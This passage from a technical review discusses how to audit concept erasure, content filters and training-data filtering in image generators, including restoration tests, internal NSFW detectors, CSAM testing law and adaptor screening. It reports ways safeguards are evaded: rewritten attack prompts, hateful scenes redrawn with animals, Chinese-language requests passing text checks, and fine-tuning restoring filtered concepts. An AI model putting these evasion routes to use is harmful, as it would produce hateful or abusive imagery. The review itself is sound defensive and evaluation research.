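Tests that supply no information about the concept are better evidence that it survived erasure. Shi and colleagues also ran the edited models with 24 settings for the noise added during generation and kept the picture with the highest detector score. This recovered the concept in 38 of the 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. Cats returned in every case for ESD-x but in only 8 percent of cases for UCE. Cats evidently survived in the ESD-x model, while the 76 percent recovery for UCE with the selected features depends much more on information the direction supplies.

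Even if the edited model can use the original model's activations, the two models need not represent the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) studied model stitching, which connects the representations of one network to the later layers of another. They successfully stitched models trained on different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Stitching usually involves training a connecting layer, which can learn which cluster stands for which class. The objection is weaker for SAE-Audit, which trains no such layer and adds one fixed direction, than for a test that supplies new values for every picture.

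### A classifier retrained without birds

The restoration test that Jang and colleagues ran on image classifiers supplies new values for every picture and includes a baseline that SAE-Audit lacks. They started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or ImageNette. They applied twelve unlearning methods to remove one class, birds from CIFAR-10 and gas pumps from ImageNette. One of the twelve, Retrain, starts from the pretrained model again and fine-tunes it without that class.

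The restoration used the SAE features that best identified the missing class in each of three layers, 20 per layer for birds and 40 for gas pumps. Switching these features off lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on other classes by about half a point at most. The table shows how often the unlearned classifiers recognized the missing class before and after restoration, using the best of the three layers.

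| Method | Birds before | Birds restored | Gas pumps before | Gas pumps restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| L1-Sparse | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 96.9% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| Finetune | 46.9% | 94.0% | 0% | 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82.0% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 86.7% | 0% | 82.3% |
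| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods only suppress the class, while EU-K, which resets whole layers, deletes it. They attribute the Retrain result to features the classifier inherited from pretraining. This is plausible because ImageNet-21K includes many kinds of birds and ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet. The pretraining data probably included both classes, so Retrain can't be treated as a model that never learned the concept.

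But the test may also be too permissive. Its strength is 10, so it adds ten times the difference between the original classifier's feature value and the unlearned classifier's. If the original value is 3, the test leaves an unlearned value of 3 unchanged but raises 2 to 12 and 0 to 30. It therefore makes the largest changes to the classifiers that kept the least of the feature. A strength of 1 would come closer to the restoration "under minimal modifications" that Jang and colleagues themselves recommend.

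Inherited features also can't fully explain why the retrained classifier outputs "bird". Pretraining could have provided features for wings and beaks, but the connection from those features to one of ten new outputs has to come from fine-tuning, and Retrain's fine-tuning included no birds. It presumably only trained the classifier to keep the "bird" score low. A strongly amplified, unfamiliar activation might lower the other nine scores until "bird" is the highest. Adding the bird features to pictures of trucks would test this, as would a matched random control, but Jang and colleagues report neither.

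The 0 percent for EU-K shows that not every classifier passes the test, but it is weaker evidence of deletion. If the reset layers come after the layer where the test adds features, they never learned to use the original features, and the earlier layers could still represent birds as well as before.

Inheritance and permissiveness probably both contribute. Either way, Retrain is a better standard of comparison than zero. For gas pumps at layer 8, restoration reached 43.4 percent for Retrain, and only L1-Sparse scored higher (84.7 percent). At layer 9, only SalUn and L1-Sparse exceeded Retrain's 84.8 percent. For most of the methods that Jang and colleagues describe as suppression, gas pumps were no easier to restore at those layers than in a classifier retrained without them.

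### Plausible features from random networks

Jang and colleagues also warn that SAEs can extract features from networks that have learned nothing. They cite a study by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The study compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models with SAEs trained on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which words activated the feature. For the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, these judgments were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained model. For the smallest models, they were less accurate for the random copies.

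Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, even in late layers, while features in later layers of trained networks depended less on individual words. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network may largely preserve. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomized networks and directly measuring how abstract the features are.

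In a later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. They fixed those parts at or near random values and trained the rest on language-model activations. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted changes to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). The study also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining 71 percent of the variance. The TopK design, which SAE-Audit uses, as do Jang and colleagues, recovered 43 percent.

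A recognizable cat in the output shows that the concept was restored, whatever the quality of the features that helped produce it. But these results limit what the restoration reveals about the generator's internal workings. Ten directions from a random dictionary, selected by the same scores, might point towards cats nearly as well. SAE-Audit doesn't test this, because its random control uses other features from a trained dictionary. An auditor could test it by repeating the procedure with an SAE whose directions stay random. If cats returned as often, the selected features would be poor evidence of how the generator represents cats.

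Randomizing the generator would be less useful. Inversion can reproduce a picture through an untrained network, but that network can't draw a cat from a prompt and an added direction. It would be certain to fail, so we would learn nothing about false alarms.

### Recovering a hidden feature with one number

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied recovery in a network small enough to trace every feature exactly. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions, so removing B's direction would remove A's too. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained the output layer to suppress B. For an input that contains only B, with size $m$, the output is $\max(0,z)$, where

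$$z=qm+b.$$

Training made the bias $b$ so negative that the output was nearly always zero. But $q$ remained positive in all 100 networks, so B still raised its own score even when that score stayed below the threshold.

Restoring only the bias to its earlier value made the output informative again. The probability that an input with B scored higher than one without it rose from 0.505, about chance, to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1 percent false alarms, the networks detected 35.5 percent of inputs containing B. The recovery was partial, but it is good evidence that the networks had retained B, because the test supplied only a single number, which can't describe what B looks like.

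Replacing $\max(0,z)$ with $|z|$ also increases the output when B is present, but this recovery is false. Suppose $qm=0.3$ and $b=-1$. With B alone, $z=-0.7$ and the output is 0.7. With A alone, which points the other way, $z=-1.3$ and the output is 1.3, so the changed network responds more strongly to A than to B. A tester who tried only inputs containing B would have wrongly concluded that the recovery worked.

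SAE-Audit uses dog prompts for the corresponding test of the cat direction. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 pictures where none was requested, so the direction's effect isn't selective. A restored cat can therefore show that the edited model can draw cats when the direction is applied, but not that it responds normally again to the word "cat".

### When nothing comes back

The small network also shows how a test can miss a concept. When Samanta and colleagues let suppression training change the encoder too, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501), and a linear probe on the four hidden numbers did little better than chance (0.511). A more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.722, detecting a trace of B that both simpler tests had missed. The trace was faint, since adding a small amount of noise reduced that score to 0.502.

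A concept can also fade without anyone targeting it. Samanta and colleagues started with networks whose output for feature B was suppressed, then trained only the other 15 outputs. The length of B's direction in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0025 because B's signal interfered with reconstructing the other features. The length didn't change when the training inputs never contained B. Ordinary training could therefore make a restoration test less effective, even if some information about the concept remains.

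In larger networks, trying to restore a concept can hide the fact that it is still there. The CF-K classifier still recognized 12.2 percent of birds without the intervention, but restoring its bird features at layer 8 lowered that to 0.1 percent.

Tests on image generators have had similarly mixed results. Three tests with more access than SAE-Audit, using learned embeddings, optimized prompts and a search over noise settings, failed to bring back Monet's style. An auditor who ran only those might have concluded that the style had been deleted, but adding a plain mean difference between activations restored his brushwork. Copying the original model's complete activations into three blocks never restored Van Gogh's style in the ESD-x model, while fine-tuning guided by the original model restored it in every test picture. Neither result proves whether the style had survived, because the fine-tuning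 supplies information of its own and a failed copy isn't proof that the style was gone.

Shi and colleagues describe a failed restoration as "never a certificate that the concept is gone". Small samples weaken the evidence further, and SAE-Audit accepts as few as 16 test cases. With no recoveries in 16 independent cases, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 17 percent at 95 percent confidence.

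### A control that never learned the concept

The most important missing control for image generators is a model that never learned the concept but shares most of its weights with the original model. An edited model can respond to the original's directions partly because it shares most of those weights. Separately trained networks organize their activations differently, so a direction that produces cats in one may be meaningless in another, and we would learn little from its failure to produce cats there.

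An invented concept makes this fairly cheap. A researcher could take a public generator, teach a copy to draw a new cartoon character, and then erase the character from that copy. The researcher would build the direction from the copy before erasure and add it to both the erased copy and the untouched generator. If $r_E$ and $r_0$ are their recovery rates, then

$$r_E-r_0$$

estimates how much of the recovery depends on what the erased copy kept. Rates of 76 and 70 percent would mean that the supplied direction and general drawing ability explain nearly everything. Rates of 76 and 5 percent would be strong evidence that the character had survived erasure. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues include a control of this kind.

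The result might not carry over to cats, which a generator learns from far more pictures over a much longer training run. For an ordinary concept, developers would have to train a generator without it, save that version as the control, continue training with the concept included, and then erase it. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that the first step is feasible on a modest scale. They trained denoisers from scratch on two public datasets after filtering out pictures of children, and used children wearing glasses as a harmless test concept. The best of the more than 20 detection methods they tried found only 94 percent of the pictures to remove, so a control trained on data filtered that way would still have seen some examples of the concept.

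Relearning tests also need such a control, because Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning could introduce the filtered concept even when the original training data did not contain it.

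## Checking filters on prompts, images and training data

A filter on prompts or finished images doesn't change the generator itself, so comparing activations before and after a developer installs one would reveal nothing. An auditor needs to know which harmful pictures the filter misses. Reviewers can look through the pictures that got past it, but this is slow when misses are rare. If one in 1,000 of those pictures is harmful, a reviewer has to look at about 1,000 to find one. A detector that reads the generator's internal state might help by picking out the pictures most worth checking.

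Prompt filters are bound to make mistakes because the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe pictures. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, used ten seeds for each prompt in I2P, a benchmark of inappropriate requests from real users. About 32 percent of the pictures were unsafe, but 83 percent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. If 30 percent of a prompt's pictures are unsafe, a filter has to either let them through or block the harmless 70 percent as well.

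### Reading the denoiser while it draws

The simplest signal is the denoiser's noise prediction. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) take this prediction from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at step 5 of 50 and pass it to a small five-layer network. They trained this detector, which they call In-Generation Detection, on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 ordinary photo captions. It classified 91.0 percent of new prompts correctly, and 93.9 percent in a second test where attack programs had rewritten most of the harmful prompts to get past filters. The best of seven prompt filters averaged 65 percent over the two tests. Much of that gap comes from where each filter's threshold is set. The probability of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.97 for the detector and 0.92 for the best filter.

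The labels are a bigger problem, because every I2P prompt counts as harmful whatever picture it produces, and by Liu and colleagues' count about two thirds of the pictures may be safe. The detector could have learned to tell prompts written for image generators from photo captions. Its accuracy gives some reason to suspect this, because it fell from 91 percent at step 5 to 81 percent at step 15, then returned to 90 percent by step 50. A detector that recognized the forming picture should do better as the picture gets clearer.

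Wukong, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, uses labels for the pictures themselves. It reads the activation $h$ that enters the U-Net's last cross-attention layer at step 10, and it reuses that layer's matrices with their roles swapped. Normally image positions produce the queries and words produce the keys. In Wukong, the names of seven harmful categories, such as violence and hate, produce the queries $Q=W_kE$, where $E$ holds their text embeddings, and the image positions produce the keys $K=W_qh$. The detector then computes

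$$F=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

where $V$ comes from $h$ through a newly trained matrix. For each category, this collects information from the parts of the picture that best match the category's name. A small network turns the result into seven probabilities, and Wukong flags the picture if any of them exceeds 0.5.

GPT-4o-mini assigned the training labels based on the finished images, with OpenAI's moderation model as a cross-check. The table gives the probability that each detector ranks an unsafe case above a safe one.

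| Test prompts | Best of seven prompt filters | Wukong |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from Wukong's own dataset | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| I2P | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| CoPro, prompts written by a language model | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Prompts rewritten by three attack programs | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.83 to 0.92 |

Wukong's lead is smallest on I2P, the only set in the table made up of real users' requests. It is largest on rewritten prompts, which makes sense because rewriting hides the request from a prompt filter but still produces the same kind of picture. The scores were almost the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. However, these models' layers differ in size, so each model presumably needed its own classifier.

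*FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide one detector for many generators. It uses the half-finished latent $z_t$ rather than the denoiser's activations. Because each generator has its own latent format, FlowGuard first turns $z_t$ into a rough picture with a linear map, $\hat x_t=Wz_t+b$. The researchers fit this map separately for each generator, to imitate its decoder, and found that 100 examples were enough. FlowGuard then blurs the picture to suppress noise and passes it to a classifier that all the generators share.

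The researchers trained the classifier on pictures from five generators and tested it on those and four others, using human labels. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. At step 20 of 50, the score was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the first five generators and between 0.74 and 0.88 on the new ones. But the classifier missed about a third of the harmful pictures from two of the new generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. An auditor who uses such a detector on another model should therefore measure again how many harmful pictures it misses.

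None of this shows that an internal detector is better than a filter that sees the finished picture. Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but they explain in an appendix that they didn't compare the two directly. GPT-4o-mini made the final decision on most of the labels, so it would get a nearly perfect score if tested against them. The FlowGuard experiments included image detectors, but only on the noisy pictures from step 20, where one of them flagged everything. The main advantage of the internal detectors is speed. Wukong gives its answer after about 1.9 seconds, while a complete picture takes more than ten. This difference matters to a company that serves millions of requests, but usually not to an auditor.

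### Where a detector and a filter disagree

An auditor could still use an internal detector as a second opinion. The filter has to record its decisions without blocking any pictures, so the audit is only possible for content that the auditor may lawfully generate. Suppose the auditor runs 10,000 requests and reviews every picture that either the filter or the detector flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The numbers in the table are invented.

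| Filter | Internal detector | Pictures | Harmful on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Flags | 400 | 380 |
| Blocks | Doesn't flag | 100 | 60 |
| Passes | Flags | 300 | 120 |
| Passes | Doesn't flag | 9,200 | 2 in a sample of 460 |

Most of the harmful pictures that the filter missed are in the third row. Reviewers find one harmful picture in every two or three there, compared with about one in 60 in a random sample of everything the filter passed. The 120 pictures in that row also show what kind of content gets through, which a developer needs to know to repair the filter.

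The last row limits how precisely the auditor can estimate the total. Two harmful pictures in a sample of 460 suggest about 40 among the 9,200, so the filter missed an estimated 160 of 600 harmful pictures, or 27 percent. But with only two cases in the sample, the true number among the 9,200 could be from about 5 to 140, so the miss rate could be between 22 and 37 percent.

A shortcut avoids the need for the sample. The filter blocked 380 of the 500 harmful pictures that the detector flagged, or 76 percent. If it also blocks 76 percent of the harmful pictures that the detector doesn't flag, then the 60 of those it blocked imply that it missed about 19. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. This works only if the filter's and the detector's mistakes are unrelated. If both miss the same kind of picture, the estimate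 is too low.

Wukong is likely to share mistakes with the filter under audit because it was trained on labels from a vision-language model. Anything that model consistently misses is labeled safe in Wukong's training data. If the filter relies on a similar model, both will probably misjudge the same pictures. A detector based on sparse autoencoder features avoids part of this problem because training the features requires no safety labels, but someone still has to decide which features indicate harm. If the developer has used the detector as a reward in safety fine-tuning, its failure to flag a picture is even weaker evidence that the picture is safe.

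False alarms also limit the method. To catch 95 percent of the harmful prompts in its plain test set, In-Generation Detection would have to flag 26 percent of the harmless ones. If 5 percent of 10,000 requests were harmful, the auditor would have to review almost 3,000 flagged requests, of which 16 percent would be harmful, only about three times the share in a random sample.

None of the three papers reports an audit of this kind, but the published results imply that there would be plenty to review. On its own test set, Wukong was right in 94.5 percent of cases, while OpenAI's moderation model, which read only the prompts, was right in 76.1 percent. Wukong was therefore right and the moderation model wrong in at least 18 percent of cases, but the paper doesn't report how many of these were misses and how many were false alarms. Liu and colleagues did use disagreement to check their labels.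 When GPT-4o-mini and the moderation model labeled a finished picture differently, GPT-4o-mini re-evaluated the picture. People then reviewed about 10 percent of all the pictures, mostly disputed ones, and largely agreed with the final labels.

That check needed no access to activations, and an auditor who can keep the finished pictures could run the comparison with a second image classifier instead of an internal detector. Reading activations would be worth the effort if it found misses that the classifier did not. An auditor could test this by adding the classifier to the table as another column and counting the misses that only the internal detector flagged.

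### Hateful pictures with animals in place of people

Hateful pictures that use animals to stand for people show how large shared blind spots can be. Propagandists have long drawn the people they hate as animals, and AI-generated pictures of this kind have spread on TikTok. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current generators produce them and current detectors recognize them. The researchers replaced the people in 65 hateful scenes with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or the toy character Labubu. Human raters then judged every picture.

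The generators returned a picture for 92.1 percent of the 14,250 planned requests, and 95.9 percent of those pictures were hateful. With text-only prompts, the share of requests that produced a hateful picture ranged from 66.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to 99.3 percent for Qwen-Image-2512. The researchers used only scenes that two annotators both considered clearly hateful, so these rates measure how the safeguards perform on a difficult kind of request, not how often ordinary users see such pictures.

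GPT Image 2 did best because it refused more often. Every picture it returned for a text request was hateful. It returned pictures for 77.3 percent of the Chinese requests and 55.8 percent of the English ones, although they described the same scenes. This suggests that checks on the text do much of the blocking and work less well in Chinese.

OpenAI built the safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5 on the same foundations as those for ChatGPT Images 2.0, with some additions. Chu and colleagues tested only the older model, through the API instead of ChatGPT, so their rates may not hold for the newer system.

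Chu and colleagues gave 4,370 of the same pictures to five image detectors, and all five missed many. GPT-5.5 recognized 73.9 percent as hateful, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7 percent, Q16 57.0 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5 percent and LlavaGuard 28.0 percent. The researchers had earlier dropped two commercial moderation services because neither detected any of 30 original pictures that still showed people.

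All five detectors missed 10.4 percent of the pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, one could multiply the five miss rates:

$$0.261\times0.323\times0.430\times0.575\times0.720\approx0.015.$$

The actual figure is about seven times as high, so the shortcut from the invented example would badly underestimate the number of misses. Adding more detectors of the same kind therefore helps much less than one would expect from their separate scores.

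The detectors seem to have failed at interpreting the pictures. In one matched pair, Q16's score for hatefulness fell from 0.73 to 0.34 when a cat replaced the person, although the stereotyped features were still there. Q16 is built on CLIP's image encoder, and CLIP still responded to the racist elements in the one cat picture that Chu and colleagues checked for this. These are selected examples, but a much larger test supports the same conclusion. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Flash describe each picture, rewrite the description with people in place of the animals, and judge the result. This raised recall from 69.2 percent for descriptions alone to 92.7 percent, with only three false alarms in 3,650 harmless pictures.

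Internal detectors have this problem too. The generator's activations probably represent the cat, its clothes and its surroundings, but whether the scene is hateful depends on what these mean together. Cywiński and Deja had already suggested that hate may not correspond to anything visible that a feature could represent. An auditor would probably do better to look for specific stereotyped elements than for a single hate feature.

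Outsiders can't try this on the leading commercial systems, because nobody outside OpenAI or Google can read the activations of GPT Image 2 or the Gemini models. Chu and colleagues worked through the models' normal interfaces. An outsider can count the harmful images a system produces but not the ones its filter blocks, so the filter's miss rate stays unknown. Outside tests can still show that a filter fails. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), researchers reported in October 2026 that they got explicit images from recent OpenAI and Google models despite the safeguards. Several of the other generators in *AnimalFarm* have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run an internal audit on those.

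### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data affects what the generator learns. OpenAI says it filters the data for its image models. OpenAI, Google and Meta have also pledged to follow recommendations that include removing pictures of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content, because a model trained on both could combine them. Creţu and colleagues tested how much protection this filter gives.

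They define security as a game. Someone who wants to misuse the model may first change it, then chooses a prompt and starting noise, generates a picture, and wins if the picture shows the unwanted content. If $r$ is the chance of winning with one picture, the chance of at least one success in $n$ pictures is $1-(1-r)^n$. Let $Q$ be the smallest $n$ for which this reaches 95 percent. The model counts as secure against this person if

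$$t_1+t_2Q\ge t_{\max},$$

where $t_1$ is the time needed to change the model, $t_2$ the time per picture, and $t_{\max}$ a period so long that misuse is impractical, such as 20 years. For a closed model, which users can't change, security depends on a very large $Q$. For an open one, changing the model would have to take about as much effort as training it from scratch.

Clean test results prove little by this standard. If a thousand pictures include no success, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that $Q$ is about a thousand or more for someone using the same approach.

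The first difficulty is that the filter makes mistakes. The 94 percent detection rate reported earlier came from a sample of CC3M, a dataset of 2.3 million captioned web images, where the method also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children. On LAION-Face, which has 34 million images, the same method found 87.3 percent of the pictures of children and missed roughly 519,000. A method that did slightly better on that dataset would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to label all of it.

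Generating abuse material to test a model is illegal, so Creţu and colleagues used images of a child wearing glasses as a substitute. Like abuse material, these images combine a filtered concept with an unfiltered one. People judged whether images from the filtered and unfiltered models showed a child wearing glasses.

Filtering made this combination only slightly harder to produce. With the filtered models unmodified, a 95 percent chance of success took at most 12 pictures with the CC3M model and at most nine with the LAION-Face model. By the formula, these figures correspond to success rates of about 23 and 30 percent per picture. The model trained on more data was easier to misuse, although its data had gone through the same filter. Creţu and colleagues expect commercial models, which learn from billions of images, to be easier still. Filtering gave open models almost no protection, because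 after fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

Even a perfect filter on training data wouldn't stop a model from learning the excluded concept later through fine-tuning. To imitate such a filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains the Spanish word for a kitten, which might have helped, so they repeated the experiment with the letters of the name scrambled and got 85 of 100.

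The model had never contained Sprigatito, so the concept was as absent as any erasure method could make it, yet fine-tuning still added it. Proving that a concept is gone from a downloadable model therefore wouldn't prove that users can't put it back. Absence offers more protection in closed models, since prompts alone failed to produce the character.

These results may not carry over to the content the filter is meant to prevent, because a child with glasses may be easier or harder to compose than that content, and the researchers can't check which. They also tested training-data filtering by itself. A closed service would filter prompts and images too, which might make even a modest increase in difficulty useful.

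### What filtering does to related concepts

Removing pictures of children also removes much of what usually appears with them. Creţu and colleagues prompted the models for "woman", "mother" and "playground" and had people rate the pictures. After filtering, mothers looked older with both datasets. With LAION-Face, women and mothers also appeared more often as paintings or other stylized images. Playgrounds became harder to produce with LAION-Face, probably because it contains only pictures with faces, and most faces on playgrounds belong to children. The children that filtered models did produce looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

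A standard measure of image quality mostly failed to detect these changes, differing significantly in only two cases across two training datasets and four test sets. A filter with fewer false alarms removed some of the side effects for LAION-Face but introduced new ones for CC3M, including fewer playgrounds, so the side effects don't come only from pictures that the filter removed by mistake.

These findings are about how pictures look. Creţu and colleagues speak of changed representation, but they didn't read any activations, and the same output could have different causes inside the model. If a filtered model draws no playground, it may have learned too little about swings and slides, or it may have learned about them without linking them to the word "playground". An auditor could prompt for the equipment by description, or start from a half-finished picture of a playground, and check whether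 features for swings and slides become active. If a description alone activated them, that would suggest a weak link to the word. The result would be less clear with a half-finished picture, because it already shows part of the playground.

The age difference raises a similar question. The filtered model may have learned what children look like from the few pictures the filter missed, or it may be adapting its representation of young adults. A better filter would help much only in the first case. An auditor could look for features that respond to children but not to young adults, then remove them and check whether the model still draws children with glasses. Training more models on data with fewer and fewer missed pictures would show at what point these features stop forming. Developers could then see how good a filter has to be, which they can't learn from a single detection rate.

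The models from this study would suit such a comparison unusually well because each filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart started from the same random weights and were trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the removed pictures. A sparse autoencoder trained on only one of the models could still miss features in the other. Training it on activations from both would reduce that risk. An auditor should also compare two unfiltered models trained from different random weights, to see how much their features differ without filtering.

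## Auditing a model without generating an image

Creţu and colleagues tested with a harmless substitute because of legal limits that apply to anyone testing whether a generator can produce child sexual abuse material. Producing such an image in a prompt test would normally be a crime, and in some countries so would attempting to produce one.

### Who may test

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that trying to generate such material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose and even if the attempt fails. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) lists what different groups may do, mainly under US law. Only law enforcement may generate the material, but police agencies might lack the budget or expertise to evaluate models. Reporting hotlines may hold it and train detectors on it, but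 they can't produce more to test a generator. Developers usually get only hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images, so they test substitute concepts or avoid such tests.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a somewhat narrower US ban. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that purely synthetic pictures are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene synthetic depictions. The ban gives testers little room in practice, because US law has no exemption for testing and a tester can't judge whether a picture is obscene before it exists. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the picture has serious artistic or other value.

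### The UK's new offence and testing defence

In the UK, making or possessing abuse images was already illegal, whether or not AI was involved. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which applies to England and Wales, also makes it a crime to make or adapt a thing for creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which would cover an adaptor file of a few megabytes. As Mai and colleagues read it, the offence depends on what the tool was intended for, so a general image generator isn't illegal merely because it could produce abuse material. These three sections were not yet in force in late August 2026.

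Section 111 allows the government to authorize testers and give them a defence against a list of offences, including making indecent images of children and possessing one of the newly banned tools. It covers tests of whether someone built or adapted a tool for prohibited material and whether a tool can be used to create it. The government can attach conditions, charge fees and create offences for breaking the conditions. The section has been in force since June 29, 2026, but it protects nobody until the government makes regulations under it. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues described the defence as not yet operational.

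The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, is helping to design the conditions for authorized testing. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says that the government will authorize a small number of organizations, such as developers and charities, and that the safeguards should prevent leaks and protect the testers' wellbeing.

AISI and Thorn, a child-safety organization, have also written a voluntary safety protocol, which Thorn (2025) announced on December 17, 2025. It recommends that developers make their models harder to prompt or adapt for abuse material, and that hosting platforms look for misuse and respond to it. A minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the protocol's title as "Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention". AISI concedes that checking base models before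 release can't fully prevent misuse, because offenders will keep trying to exploit open models afterwards.

### Gaussian probing

Offenders often use LoRA adaptors to specialize open models, and they share these adaptors. Hosting platforms would like to screen adaptors before anyone downloads them, but CivitAI, one of the largest platforms, reported that users trained hundreds of thousands in a single month. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a screening method, Gaussian probing, that needs no prompts and generates no images.

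The auditor loads an adaptor $\Delta$ into its base model, fills the latent grid with random Gaussian noise $\nu_j$ and runs the denoiser for $T$ steps. At each step, a program records the activation $H^{(t)}$ of a chosen layer. Averaging over all steps and over $m$ samples of noise, called probes, gives

$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j).$$

A linear classifier then converts $\Phi(\Delta)$ to a probability for each class, such as ordinary content, adult content or child abuse material. In practice the researchers combine several layers. Every adaptor gets the same noise, so differences between adaptors don't come from the noise.

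To explain why they read activations instead of weights, Suriyakumar and colleagues use an approximation for small weight changes:

$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu)-H^{(t)}(0;\nu)\approx J_t\,\text{vec}(\Delta),$$

where $\text{vec}(\Delta)$ lists all the weight changes and $J_t$ measures how sensitive the activation is to each one. Suppose there are only two weights and $J_t=(2,0)$. Adaptors that change the weights by $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$ both shift the activation by 2. A classifier that reads raw weights sees two very different adaptors, but the difference has no effect on this activation.

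The program never decodes a latent, so nobody sees a picture. However, the experiments ran 30 denoising steps, and a complete run ends with a latent that the ordinary decoder could turn into a picture. Mai and colleagues report that official guidance in the UK and the US treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. They discuss this in relation to model weights, which convert into an image far less directly than a finished latent would. An adaptor trained heavily on one kind of picture may well drift towards it even without a prompt, so a platform should get legal advice before running this test on suspect files. Stopping the run early, while the latent is still mostly noise, might reduce the risk.

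### Recognizing the dataset instead of the content

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on adaptors they had trained themselves. They trained 1,000 on ordinary pictures from seven datasets and 1,000 on adult pornography from three datasets, after screening the pornography to remove abuse material. They varied the training settings at random so that a classifier couldn't use them to tell the two groups apart. They used three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, and 1,024 probes per adaptor. For comparison, they trained a classifier on raw weights, compressed by random projection to 256 numbers per layer.

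Both classifiers were almost perfect when the training and test adaptors came from the same datasets. The researchers had trained each adaptor for a number of steps chosen at random from four values, the lowest of which was one. A single step can hardly have changed what the model draws, yet the classifiers evidently identified most of the one-step adaptors too. Their accuracy is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because they were detecting what an adaptor had been trained on, which it can't always produce.

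In a harder test, the classifier was trained without adaptors from one ordinary and one adult dataset, then tested on them. Both methods still worked well. Raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and Gaussian probing did better on SDXL.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suspected that classifiers trained on raw weights were partly recognizing the datasets through incidental properties of the pictures. To check, they trained classifiers to tell which dataset in a pair an adaptor came from. A method that responds only to sexual content should succeed when one dataset is ordinary and the other adult, and do no better than chance when both are of the same kind. Gaussian probing followed this pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, whereas classifiers using raw weights could distinguish even datasets of the same kind. On SDXL, Gaussian probing also seemed to pick up some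 dataset identity, and SDXL was the only model on which it performed best on the harder test.

These results show that raw weights contain information about the dataset, but they don't fully explain why raw weights did better on two models. The classifier wasn't trained on adaptors from the held-out datasets, so it couldn't have learned to recognize those datasets. Information about the dataset could have helped only if the held-out datasets shared incidental traits, such as resolution or compression, with others of the same kind.

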